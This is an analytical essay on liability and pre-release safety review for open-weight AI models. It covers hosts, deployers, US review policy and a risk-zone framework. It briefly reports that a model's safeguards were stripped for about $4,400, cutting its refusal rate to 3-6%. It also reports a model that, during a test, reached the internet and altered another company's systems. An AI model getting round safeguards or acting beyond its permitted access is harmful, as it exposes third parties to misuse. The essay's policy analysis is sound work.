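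Host liability would have drawbacks beyond higher prices. A liable host might block defenders along with attackers, as the hosted models did after the Hugging Face break-in. Some customers would switch to hosts abroad, and an attacker with enough hardware would run a private copy. Host liability should therefore work best against opportunists using very large models.

Large hosts might pass some of the cost back to the foreign developer. Moonshot requires them to negotiate a separate agreement for Kimi K3, and a host that expected to pay for misuse could demand a lower fee or a safer model.

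A website that only distributes weights has much less control than a host. Making it strictly liable for every model it carries would probably force it to close or to accept models from only a few large developers. A duty to remove plainly dangerous derivative models would be less of a burden. American websites would probably argue that Section 230, the law that protects them from many claims over what users post, already covers uploaded weights, but it is unclear whether courts would agree.

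According to Tse and colleagues, the main controls left after a model is published are identity checks and monitoring by the platforms that distribute it and the companies that deploy it. They also point out that people often upload derivative models without the original licence's restrictions. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, suggests that the Commerce Department set best practices for testing by cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers.

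Companies such as Airbnb that deploy foreign models are easy to identify and can usually pay. If a faulty AI assistant injures a customer, the company could be liable for its own carelessness, and it would be unlikely to recover the money from a Chinese developer with which it has no contract. It therefore has reason to test the model first, and widespread demand for safer models might influence developers in China. But deployers can't control what criminals do with other copies, so making deployers pay for those crimes would only make legitimate use more expensive.

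### Why economists combine liability with rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage over safety regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and that it is usually cheaper to run because courts act only when someone is harmed. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Since each method has weaknesses, he concluded that society should often use both.

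Both reasons for regulation apply to open weights. A developer that could not pay for a disaster takes too little care, and victims often cannot identify the model. But Shavell's point about knowledge also applies, because developers usually understand their models better than officials do.

In the filtering example, filtering cost $20m and prevented $250m of harm. Under liability alone, the developer would filter only if it expected to pay for more than 8% of the harm. If the law required filtering, an inspector could check the training data before anyone was hurt, and nobody would have to trace an attack. If the inspector had an 80% chance of noticing that the developer hadn't filtered, any fine above $25m would make filtering cheaper than skipping it. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1m, which would be far too low.

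Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it can discourage developers from testing their models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks properly.

If the law only required tests, developers worried about lawsuits would still have reason to make the tests as easy as possible. This supports Ramakrishnan's preference for giving outsiders real authority over them.

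### The American review

Review before release is voluntary in the United States. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, mainly so it can test the models' hacking ability. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

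Officials showed the details to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the review covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they might extend the review to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

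It is unclear whether the White House made that change. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September, and Bot Mutiny adds that the government has since withheld the text in a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that excluding open-weight models from the review makes no sense. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to test its successor less rigorously just because Meta planned to publish the weights. This seems right, since Meta can later correct a model it hosts but can't correct other people's copies.

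Including open models in the review would not by itself bring in Chinese developers, because participation is voluntary. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, the American government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

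MacCarthy would require companies to comply with American safety rules before they could sell to the American market. This could influence Alibaba, which wants cloud customers, more than a company that earns nothing there. He also wants an agreement with China, which would address leakage more directly than any national rule.

### What the November framework asks for

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, describes what a careful developer would do before release. It applies only to models near the frontier. Z.ai's participation shows that at least one Chinese developer accepts the case for such work in principle.

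Tse and colleagues ask developers to test the most dangerous version anyone could make from the weights. Testers should remove the model's refusals, train it for harmful tasks and examine it with full access to its internals. The developer should then compare the results with existing tools and closed models to estimate the marginal harm. A model that exceeds the best closed ones needs the most thorough tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks.

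The developer then puts the release in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including from modified versions | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages or restrict access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

A given level of dangerous ability should count as more serious in an open model than in a hosted one, because the developer can't restrict access to an open model later. A model's zone also depends on how well society can cope. A model that is good at hacking might be yellow while most software has unpatched flaws and green after defenders have fixed them.

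Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of staged release. The company first let approved security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The House chairs report that American testers found the newest model from Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, to be the most capable open model at hacking so far. Bot Mutiny reports that removing the model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. If that model was GLM-5.3, as seems likely, the staged release gave defenders time, but the published model was still easy to misuse.

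The framework is voluntary and sets no penalties. The developer decides which zone its own model belongs in, although it gains from publishing and expects to pay for little of the harm. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model to cause harm. The framework could still affect liability, because a court might treat its tests as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

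### The case against review before release

The researcher Burak Oktenli defends the exclusion of open models in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that a government can test one version of a model, but people will soon make thousands of others. The test could be out of date within days while users still believed the government had approved the model. He would instead test systems in use, along with their tools and permissions.

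His objection is stronger against a test of the original model with its refusals intact than against the tests Tse and colleagues recommend, which try to anticipate what an attacker would do. Those tests can still miss later improvements, so passing one should not count as proof of safety. Testing systems in use would help with a bank's AI agent, but not with a criminal's private copy, because the criminal won't submit it for inspection.

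Oktenli also argues that compulsory review would favour large companies, which can pay lawyers and withstand the delay, and would help China by slowing American open models. Secrecy adds to the large companies' advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Published rules that covered only models near the frontier would spare most small developers. The concern about China is harder to answer, because a delay hurts American developers most when a comparable Chinese model is already available, which is also when the review prevents the least harm.

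Other critics say a ban on a model that failed its review would be useless, since people share weights around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people find models on sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. A ban would therefore make a dangerous model much less convenient to find or run, as bans do with other illegal goods. This would stop some opportunists but few state agencies, and it would work better if the review came before publication, when no copies were circulating.

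Reviewers can also mistakenly block useful models. An official who approves a model that later helps cause a disaster will face an inquiry, but hardly anyone will notice the research or cheaper services lost when an official blocks a useful one.
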